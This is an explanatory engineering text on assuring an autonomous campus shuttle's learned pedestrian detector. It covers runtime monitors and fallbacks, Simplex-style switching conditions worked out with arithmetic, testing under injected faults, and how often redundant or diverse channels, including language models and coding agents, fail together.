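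Often the best strategy is to withdraw before conditions change. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Before the next storms, the company stopped all service in the city from 4 am on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A weather forecast gives an operator hours to bring vehicles home, but it can't predict a burst water main, so the vehicles still need their own response to flooding.

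### Testing that control works

A control point that works on a fault-free vehicle may fail on a faulty one. Testers should therefore disable the component that a command is meant to bypass and then send the command. For the shuttle, they would freeze the detector's computer, cut the network, drain the battery to its permitted minimum and delay the camera images, each time with a dummy in the path. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for such fault injection and for recording whether the system detects the fault, contains it and switches to a suitable response.

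They also have to measure the time from each command to its physical effect and check the slowest results. Suppose that 197 of 200 stop commands take 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes and three take 0.9 seconds. The average is 0.31 seconds, within a limit of 0.5 seconds, but 1.5% of the commands arrive too late. A late response counts as a failure, so all of the roughly 3,000 test stops needed to support a limit of 10⁻³ for the stop circuit must be on time. At one stop a minute, the tests take 50 hours on a closed track. The brakes' stricter budget of 10⁻⁶ has to be supported by conventional analysis of simple hardware.

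Some tests should try to make the shuttle accept commands it must refuse, such as a release from someone without authority, an expired command that arrives late, or a request to restart the detector while the shuttle is moving. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four cases at the edge of the operating domain: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each case, the testers check for early, late, false and missed recognition, and for a state that lasts for too short or too long a time. Physical tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so simulation and analysis have to cover the rest.

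The people in the control chain need testing as well. An unannounced drill gives a more realistic response time than one the operator expects. The university should also have all 20 shuttles send requests at once, while the mobile network is slowed down and someone is calling the emergency number, and measure how long the last shuttle waits. After the San Francisco power cut, SFMTA asked regulators to require fleet operators to have emergency plans and to test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on-road exercises. It also asked that these requirements scale with the size of the fleet.

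## Pairing the AI component with a monitor and a fallback

When the shuttle's detector is wrong, a device called the monitor must send a stop command that reaches the brakes in time to prevent a collision. The function that then takes over is the fallback, which can be as simple as full braking. Designers have several standard ways to connect the monitor and fallback to a learned component, and each covers different failures.

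### From a simple check to runtime assurance

| Pattern | What goes in | What decides | What comes out | Failures covered | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity checker with re-run | The model's output | Fixed rules | The output, or a request to run the model again | Implausible outputs that another run corrects | Plausible errors; errors that recur |
| Active monitor | The model's inputs, outputs or both | A conventional check of validity | The output, or a flag that it is invalid | Wrong or late outputs | Loss of the function, because nothing replaces a rejected output |
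| Parallel backup | The same task for model and backup | The model component's self-test | The model's output or the backup's | A model that stops responding | Wrong outputs that the self-test misses |
| Monitor and backup combined | As for the active monitor | The separate monitor | The model's output or the backup's | Wrong, late and missing outputs | Errors the monitor misses; failures of the backup |
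| Runtime assurance | Trusted measurements and the model's proposed action | A monitor that checks whether the fallback can still keep the system safe | The proposed action or the fallback's | Any failure that leads to a hazard the monitor checks for | Other hazards; wrong measurements; late switching |

The Safety Critical Systems Club expects even the best learned components to produce wrong outputs orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software. It describes the validity checker as attractively simple. But a fixed model gives the same answer to the same image, so the software has to change the image before trying again, for example by brightening it. On the shuttle, another run would take up to 0.5 seconds, and the time budget has only 0.4 seconds in reserve. The pattern better suits tasks without a tight deadline, such as sorting medical scans overnight.

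An active monitor rejects a bad output without supplying a better one. Fenn and colleagues point out that this pattern assumes that losing the function matters less than performing it wrongly. That is true of the shuttle, which can stop, but not of an aircraft's flight controls. The monitor also needs a way to recognise a bad output. If it receives only the output, it can't reject a false "clear", because the detector correctly gives the same report whenever the path is empty. If it also receives the image, it has to work out whether the path is clear, which is the detector's job.

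With a parallel backup, the main component has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. This works for a crashed program, but a detector that misses a crouching student has no internal sign that anything is wrong. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned components can diagnose such errors, so they consider a combination in which a separate monitor switches to the backup.

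The backup is usually less capable than the model, since otherwise the model would be unnecessary. Designers have to estimate how often the system will use the backup, because a crude one that is tolerable once a month may be useless if it has to handle a large share of inputs. The three checks on the runway detector described earlier rejected about 41% of all images, and a backup would have to handle all of those.

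Runtime assurance develops the combined pattern further. The monitor, the switch and the fallback form a wrapper around the learned component, and developers assure the wrapper to a higher level than the component. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system is running. The fallback does not have to do the same job as the main controller, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, the shuttle's fallback only has to stop the shuttle, not drive it to the library.

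The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to establish only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and that a pull-up would still work, not why the pilot had stopped flying.

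### The switching condition

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues express this with three sets of states. The constraint set, *C_A*, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The backup set, *C_B*, contains states in which the system can remain safely, such as standing still clear of any obstacle. The safe set, *C_S*, contains the states from which the fallback can reach the backup set without breaking a rule on the way. If φ(*t*; *x*) is the state that the system reaches when the fallback has controlled it for *t* seconds from state *x*, then

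*C_S* = { *x* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in *C_A* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and φ(*T*; *x*) is in *C_B* }

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor that checks only the constraint set would not raise the alarm until the car hit the wall.

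The monitor passes on the main controller's command unchanged if that command would keep the system in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes the fallback's command. If the measurements and the model of the vehicle's motion are accurate, this keeps the system safe whatever the main controller does. Developers can therefore retrain the main controller, which may change every few months, without verifying the monitor again.

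The monitor checks the state only at intervals, so it needs an additional margin. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, switches to the fallback when the robot could leave the safe region within two checking periods. If the monitor waited until only one period was left, the robot might cross the boundary just before the next check.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it as a formula, or have the computer simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state at every check. Hobbs and colleagues call these the explicit and implicit approaches. A formula is quick to evaluate, but for complicated systems it may be impossible to find or may exclude many safe states. A simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but it tests only a finite number of points along the path, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. A formula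 is enough for full braking in a straight line, but clearing a level crossing at walking pace would probably need a simulation.

### A monitor for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle has a laser scanner, or lidar, that measures the distance *d* to the nearest solid object in its path. Its speed is *v*, and full braking slows it by *a* = 1.45 m/s², which stops it from 15 km/h within 6 metres. The shuttle must stay at least 1 metre from the object. For a stationary object, the three sets are:

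- Constraint set: *d* ≥ 1
- Backup set: *d* ≥ 1 and *v* = 0
- Safe set: *d* ≥ 1 + *v*² / (2*a*)

The lidar scans every 0.1 seconds, and the monitor and brake controller together take 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes. If the monitor lets one scan pass without acting, the brakes can't start for another 0.4 seconds. It therefore has to brake as soon as

*d* < 1 + 0.4*v* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 15 km/h, this distance is 1 + 1.7 + 6 = 8.7 metres. At 6 km/h, the limit while passing parked vehicles, it is about 2.6 metres. The monitor should set *v* to the highest speed the vehicle could reach before the brakes act, since faulty driving software may accelerate.

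This condition gives the detector time to respond before the monitor intervenes. If a person appears 12 metres ahead and the camera, detector and brake controller take their allotted 0.8 seconds, the shuttle begins to brake when the person is 8.7 metres away. From then on, the required distance shrinks faster than the actual distance, so the monitor does not intervene. If the detector is slower and uses some of the reserve, the monitor applies the brakes first.

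The monitor should not return control too early, because by the same arithmetic the shuttle satisfies the condition again just after the monitor applies the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the system is back in the safe set, and "latched" if it waits for a separate release condition. An unlatched monitor would release the brakes after a scan or two, the faulty driving software would speed up again, and the passengers would feel a series of jerks. The shuttle's monitor should keep braking to a standstill and then wait for the release procedure.

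The calculation depends on the lidar's ability to detect objects. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a conventional lidar algorithm whose limits follow from geometry. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres for the shuttle. The algorithm is then certain to detect a person lying on the path, 0.25 metres high, only within 7.5 metres. To be sure of stopping for that person, the shuttle must travel at no more than 13.7 km/h. The designers can lower the speed limit, buy a better lidar, or state in the safety case that the monitor does not cover people lying down.

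The assumption that the object is stationary matters even more. If a person walks towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s, they cover 4.9 metres while the shuttle reacts and stops, so the monitor would have to brake at 13.6 metres instead of 8.7. A monitor that assumed every object could approach at this speed would stop the shuttle for each lamp post at the edge of a bend. If a person steps out 5 metres ahead, the shuttle is already outside the safe set, even if the person stands still, and braking might only reduce the impact speed from 15 to about 10 km/h.

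### The conditions for the highest assurance level

Fenn and colleagues attach three conditions to a wrapper at level A: the learned function must reach level C, the monitor must detect all of the function's failure conditions, and no failure of the function may disable the monitor. Isolating the monitor can satisfy the last condition, but the other two are harder to meet.

Level C is difficult because a pedestrian detector has no complete written requirements to check it against. The wrapper should in theory make this condition unnecessary by protecting against any behaviour of the main controller, but it covers only the hazards written into the constraint set. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

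Detecting every failure condition is hard. Many checks for unfamiliar inputs are learned models, so their own reliability is also in question. Checking that the system is inside its operating domain requires a complete description of that domain, which may not exist for a perception task. Some failures also occur on inputs that look ordinary, and designers cannot write rules for failures they did not anticipate. A monitor that receives its data at a slightly different time from the model may also compare the model's output with the wrong image.

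The shuttle's lidar monitor avoids part of this problem because it checks whether the shuttle is about to lose the ability to stop, rather than looking for failures of the detector. The result is the same whether the detector missed the student, reported her too late or crashed. Winther and Fredriksen similarly distinguish monitoring an AI's outputs from monitoring the state of the system it controls. Monitoring the state leaves the AI more freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment, but it works only if the system changes slowly enough for the fallback to take over in time.

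The monitor still doesn't detect all failure conditions. For example, it can't prevent needless stops when the detector reports people who aren't there. If the driving software steers towards an open trench, the lidar may find no solid object that would trigger a stop. The designers need to record which of the listed hazardous scenarios the monitor covers.

Winther and Fredriksen argue that when conventional control logic serves as the fallback, the safety case must show that the monitor detects when the system has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe, that the fallback can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail. Winther and Fredriksen prefer to add an independent safety function, because the monitor and fallback then serve mainly to avoid needless shutdowns. On the shuttle, the driving software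 could switch to a simple rule-based mode when the detector looks unreliable, while the lidar monitor and its brake circuit remain separate from both.

The switch can become complicated. A system with several monitors and fallbacks may have to choose between stopping, clearing a crossing and continuing slowly, based on uncertain information. Fenn and colleagues warn that assuring this decision may be as hard as assuring the learned function. That is a good reason to keep the number of fallbacks small. If the designers can specify the decision precisely, they may be able to verify it formally.

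### Replacing uncertain values with worst-case values

Some learned components estimate a quantity, such as how slippery the road is. If an estimate is doubtful, the software can replace it with a cautious value while the rest of the system keeps running. Fenn and colleagues call this value overriding.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a truck following another on a motorway. The gap the following truck needs depends on how hard the truck ahead can brake, which depends on the friction between that truck's tyres and the road. A learned model estimates the friction coefficient. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the truck ahead could then stop sooner than expected.

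In the simplest version, the "uncertainty supervisor", the model supplies a friction estimate and the probability that it is too low. If this probability exceeds a limit, the supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest friction that could occur. A "safety margin selector" instead receives the probability of error for every possible value and chooses a value whose probability of error is within the limit. Each version can also be adaptive, with a limit that varies with the situation. In the simulation, the limit was 10⁻⁵ while a driver supervised the truck and 10⁻⁶ otherwise.

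At a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, always assuming the worst case required an average gap of 14.7 metres. The supervisor reduced this to 12.6 metres, the margin selector to 10.6 and the adaptive margin selector to 10.4, which is 29% less than the worst-case gap. At a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best version also shortened the gap by 4.3 metres, but the worst-case gap was 33.4 metres, so the reduction was only 13%. The simulation calculated the probability of error from the same distribution that described the friction, so its uncertainty estimates were correct by construction, whereas a real model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

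Fenn and colleagues object to using the pattern in aviation. Replacing a doubtful estimate with the worst case is cautious, but the rest of the time the software uses the estimate and reduces the safety margin. Aircraft designers keep such margins partly for adverse conditions that nobody has defined or foreseen, and an estimate of uncertainty can't account for those conditions. If many systems each reduce their margins slightly to improve performance, aviation as a whole can gradually become riskier without anyone deciding that it should. The adaptive versions are also circular. They relax the limit in low-risk situations, but recognising such a situation may require the perception that the pattern is supposed to protect.

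Groß and colleagues reply in effect that permanent worst-case assumptions can make a system useless. That is a fair objection for trucks on a motorway, where saving a few metres per vehicle adds up to more road capacity. The shuttle has little to gain, because its 6-metre stopping distance already covers wet asphalt and a model that recognised dry asphalt would save perhaps a second or two per stop.

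Value overriding also can't restore a person whom the detector missed, because there is no value to replace. A related method that Fenn and colleagues discuss has the same limitation. In that method, conventional software enlarges every box that a detector draws so that the whole object is certain to lie inside, but the mathematical proof of this applies only to objects that the detector has found.

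### When the monitor needs machine learning

A conventional monitor has more serious limits in faster vehicles, which can't safely stop for every solid object. Bloomfield and Rushby consider using the automatic emergency braking found in ordinary cars as a guard for a self-driving car. They cite a US classification of accidents with 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, such braking systems helped to some extent when a car was about to run into the one ahead, but they were no help against side-on crashes at junctions. The main driving system would also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to trigger the emergency brakes.

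They also give the contrary view that a set of simple guards might be enough, because a vehicle has few possible responses in the last second before an accident, essentially braking or swerving, however the accident develops. Developers would have to show that the guards always choose the right response, which nobody has yet done for city traffic.

A monitor with learned perception could recognise danger earlier and respond more gently, but developers would have to assure that perception. The collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows how such perception can fail even when the sensors work. The car's radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, switching back and forth several times, and it never established a path for her. Bloomfield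 and Rushby suggest that a safety system could do without such labels and surround every object with a protective box. This is easier, but they concede that it would still be challenging to assure.

Their preferred solution is to put a learned safety system between the main system and a conventional emergency backup. Suppose the main system identifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system that detects the obstruction earlier could change lanes in time. The safety case relies on the conventional backup for safety. The middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, and modest evidence is enough to show that it does. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system reduces how often the shutdown system has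 to act.

This helps only if a conventional backup can deal with the hazard. If none can, Bloomfield and Rushby rate the whole architecture as weakly assured at best. The shuttle can also use a learned monitor, such as the one that checks the detector's activations for signs that it has missed people, if the monitor has limited authority. It may lower the speed limit but not cancel a stop that the lidar has triggered. Its errors can then make the ride slower and less comfortable, but they can't disable the simpler protection.

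### Whether the monitor should share the main system's sensors

The argument for separate sensors is that a monitor can't protect against a danger missing from its data. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise several published car safety systems for checking planned actions against the main system's own picture of the surroundings. If the perception software has missed a pedestrian, the check will approve a plan to drive into them.

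Fenn and colleagues report an opposing argument by Jha, Rushby and Shankar from 2020, that a monitor should use the main system's inputs instead of its own cheap sensors. The first reason is that designers will always give the main system better sensors and more computing power than the monitor, so a monitor with its own sensors may have a poorer picture of the world than the system it is supposed to correct. The second is that the two pictures will differ in harmless ways, and each difference can cause a false alarm.

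The main system and the monitor can also share sensors but use separate software to interpret the data. This protects against faults in the model but not against a blinded sensor. Either arrangement adds less protection the more often the main system and the monitor fail on the same occasions.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour having several different perception systems build a single picture of the surroundings together. The software uses this picture to predict what the sensors should report next, and corrects it when the prediction is wrong. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from the images, a slower, more deliberate process looks for an explanation instead of simply deleting the car. It might suspect that a white truck, which the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds, is blocking the view, and add that truck to the picture. The idea is attractive because prediction errors give continuous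 feedback on how accurate the picture is. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to justify only modest confidence, so a system that needs more confidence would still require a conventional backup.

A modest separate lidar is enough for the shuttle's monitor, which only has to detect solid objects. The more information a monitor has to extract from a scene, the stronger the argument for giving it the main system's data.

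### Letting the monitor use the model's outputs

A monitor can also use the main model's conclusions. Safety standards normally prohibit this, because an error in the model could then disable the protection against that error. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when it might be acceptable. The paper starts from Perception Simplex, in which a lidar monitor stops the car if the learned system has missed an obstacle. This monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

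In the new design, the monitor and the driving software pass information to each other. When the monitor finds a planned action unsafe, it can send the driving software the obstacle's position and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the monitor's check; otherwise, the monitor brakes. This preserves safety as long as the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the monitor operates within the limits for which its developers verified it.

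The monitor may use an output of the learned system only if that output is independent of the obstacle detection that the monitor guards. Bansal and colleagues define independence by drawing the software as a network of functions, with arrows for the flow of information. Lane detection, for example, qualifies if no chain of arrows connects it with obstacle detection in either direction. The monitor may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, such as a shared step that prepares the images, because one fault there could cause errors in both. Bansal and colleagues also exclude anything calculated from the detected obstacles, because this would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

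With lane information, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from a run without one. Each combination had ten runs:

| Software | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
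|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The learned driving system in this simulator couldn't accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the requests for a new plan separately, in another simulator. In 29 of the 39 runs there with an obstacle in the car's lane, the car changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop and completed its route. Nobody has yet tested both directions together.

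Ten runs without a collision would on their own show only that the failure probability is below about 26%, at 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions. The analysis assumes that all sensors work, that obstacles don't move towards the car, and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, like a car with faulty brakes.

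The comparison with brakes is not entirely convincing, because using the lane information creates a new way to fail. If the learned system misses an obstacle and also places the lane boundary wrongly, the monitor may treat an obstacle directly ahead as one in the next lane. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the probability of an accident is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and

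*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

with Synergistic Simplex. If *f*₁ is 0.2, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.56, compared with 0.92 for the learned system alone. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal, but with these invented figures it is not. It remains small overall only if the two faults rarely occur together, and low sun or heavy rain could cause both.

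The shuttle could use similar zones, defined by its position on a stored map of the loop instead of by learned lane detection. It couldn't ignore people beside the path, though, because they move. Someone crossing at 1.5 m/s covers 4.9 metres while the shuttle reacts and stops from 15 km/h, but only about 2.3 metres if it is travelling at 6 km/h. The monitor could therefore lower the speed limit to 6 km/h whenever the lidar detects an unmapped object within 5 metres of the path, and brake when an object is in the path.

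## Redundant components and how often they fail together

The lidar monitor gives the shuttle a second way to detect a person in its path. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, the two together can meet the shuttle's budget of one in 100,000 only if they rarely fail on the same demand.

### Ways to combine redundant components

A recovery block runs one version of a program at a time. The software saves its state, runs the primary version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the software restores the saved state and runs an alternative version. It outputs the first result that passes. This suits calculations without a tight deadline, because restoring the software's state does not return a moving shuttle to its earlier position. A detector's acceptance test would also have to recognise a false "clear", which is as hard for the test as for an active monitor.

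In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority's result.

A self-checking component contains two versions of a program and passes on their result only if they agree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two early examples, both of which had a safe response to disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. In railway control around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

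A model ensemble runs several trained models and averages their scores or takes a vote. With pedestrian detectors, the software must first match the boxes that different models draw around the same person. For the same reason, developers have to measure an ensemble's reliability person by person. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) extends two existing reliability measures to individual objects.

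The shuttle uses a simpler rule, called one-out-of-two, and brakes if either the detector or the lidar monitor finds someone. If each channel independently misses one person in 1,000, both miss the same person once in a million demands. A majority vote among three such channels would fail three times as often, because any of the three pairs can outvote the remaining channel. The disadvantage of one-out-of-two is that either channel can also trigger an unnecessary stop, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If each does so once every 50 hours, passengers experience one every 25 hours.

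### Copies and diversity

Identical copies help against random failures but not against systematic ones. Three copies of the detector would all miss the student crouching against the low sun, so the voter would report a clear path. Redundant components therefore need to be diverse, meaning they differ in ways that make them fail on different demands.

Developers can train two detectors on different images to give them different gaps, but both sets may lack crouching people. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often have another AI system label their images, and its mistakes can then end up in every model trained on those labels. Developers can also use different types of model, but low sun washes out the image for all of them. Separate teams won't copy each other's mistakes, but they may make the same ones if they learned from the same textbooks.

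The specification is easy to overlook as a source of shared faults. If both teams receive a definition of "pedestrian" that leaves out people in wheelchairs, both may build a channel that ignores them. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which one author wrote three specifications in different languages, and they call the independence of those specifications "syntactic only". The specification of the shuttle's lidar monitor differs in substance, because the monitor has to find solid objects and doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian.

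The redundant component also has a different sensor, which is probably the most valuable difference. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a radar that keeps measuring distances while direct sunlight blinds the camera. But the paper warns that this protection can fail if software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or if bad conditions coincide with a worn sensor.

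### What happened when separate teams wrote the same program

Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

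Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if their failures had been independent. In fact this happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

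The average benefit from diversity is a poor guide to how much a particular pair of programs will benefit. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, yet other pairs of faulty programs never failed together.

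In one subtle shared mistake, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute such mistakes to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification. They caution that they tested only one problem and that N-version programming may still be useful, though less so than if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby cite the Airbus fleets' flight controls as evidence in its favour. These use diverse software and, as of 2012, had apparently had no critical failure where they used it.

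Programs can fail together without containing the same mistake, because some demands are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's demands occur in low sun, and that two camera-based detectors each fail on 10% of these and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which low-sun demands each detector fails on, both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

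of all demands, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ that we would get by multiplying their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula:

P(both fail) = *p_A* · *p_B* + Cov(*θ_A*, *θ_B*)

Here *θ_A* and *θ_B* are the probabilities that the two channels fail on a given kind of demand. The covariance is positive if the same demands are difficult for both channels, and negative if demands that are difficult for one are easy for the other. A camera that fails only in low sun and a lidar that fails only in thick fog would rarely fail together.

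In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined different agents, models and programming languages to produce 69 versions, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was that many versions calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs, they failed on exactly the same tests.

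Ron and colleagues still found voting useful. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes such an outlier. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake outvote the third.

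### Models that make the same mistakes

Most of the recent measurements of how often trained models fail together come from language models, which researchers can easily compare on thousands of questions with known answers. The figures don't apply to a camera paired with a lidar, but they test the common assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

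Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A lawyer can't get that 98.4% accuracy without knowing which model to believe. The shuttle doesn't need to know which channel is right, because it can safely stop whenever any channel reports a person. It fails to stop only if all of them miss the person.

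*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction. Estimates based on pairs can be too low, so designers who add a third channel should count how often all three fail together.

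Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined pairs of models that judge whether statements are true. If the models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between these errors, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement from its internal activations by two methods. With the first method, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the second, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families than within them. They conclude that the choice of family matters less than accuracy.

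That conclusion depends on the high error rates in their tests. When models are wrong about a fifth of the time, many of their errors coincide by chance, regardless of the correlation. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the channels rarely fail together by chance, and the correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures. At a correlation of 0.26, two such channels would fail together on about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, 26 times the shuttle's budget.

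### The shuttle's shared fraction

Engineers often describe the dependence between two channels by the shared fraction *β*. This is the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause and therefore affect both. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is

P = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For small *p*, *β* is practically the same as the correlation *ρ*. With *p* = 10⁻³, the shuttle's figures are:

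| Shared fraction | From common causes | From coincidence | Total per demand | Within 10⁻⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 0.5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | No |

The last row describes identical copies with only systematic faults. After the brakes' share, the budget has 9 × 10⁻⁶ left for the two channels, so the shared fraction can be at most about 0.8%. This means that when the detector misses someone, the lidar monitor can miss the same person in at most about 1 in 125 cases.

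If the shared fraction is 5%, adding a third channel with the same common causes doesn't help, because the first term stays the same. More reliable channels help, but only in proportion to their improvement. Each channel would have to fail on no more than about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, and testers would need about 17,000 failure-free demands per channel, instead of 3,000, to show this.

### Justifying the shared fraction

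Testers can measure the shared fraction directly by checking, each time the detector misses someone, whether the lidar monitor missed them too. To show with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 0.8%, they need about 375 detector misses, and the monitor must catch the person every time. The detector misses one person in 1,000, so this takes about 375,000 demands. Testing the whole shuttle against its budget would take 300,000, so splitting it into channels does not reduce the testing needed if the fraction is measured this way.

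Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that components fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it instead. Bloomfield and Rushby also see no feasible way to validate independence, but they think developers can justify modest confidence in it and detect signs that it is absent.

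Testers can look for such signs by staging situations in which the detector is known to fail, such as a dummy crouching against a low sun. Running 375 trials at 100 a day would take four days. A single miss by the monitor would raise the upper limit on the shared fraction to about 1.3%, which is too high. Even with no misses, the result would cover only the causes of failure that the testers had thought of.

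These tests need real sensors. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart whose safety monitor used lidar to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance badly, which had not happened in simulation.

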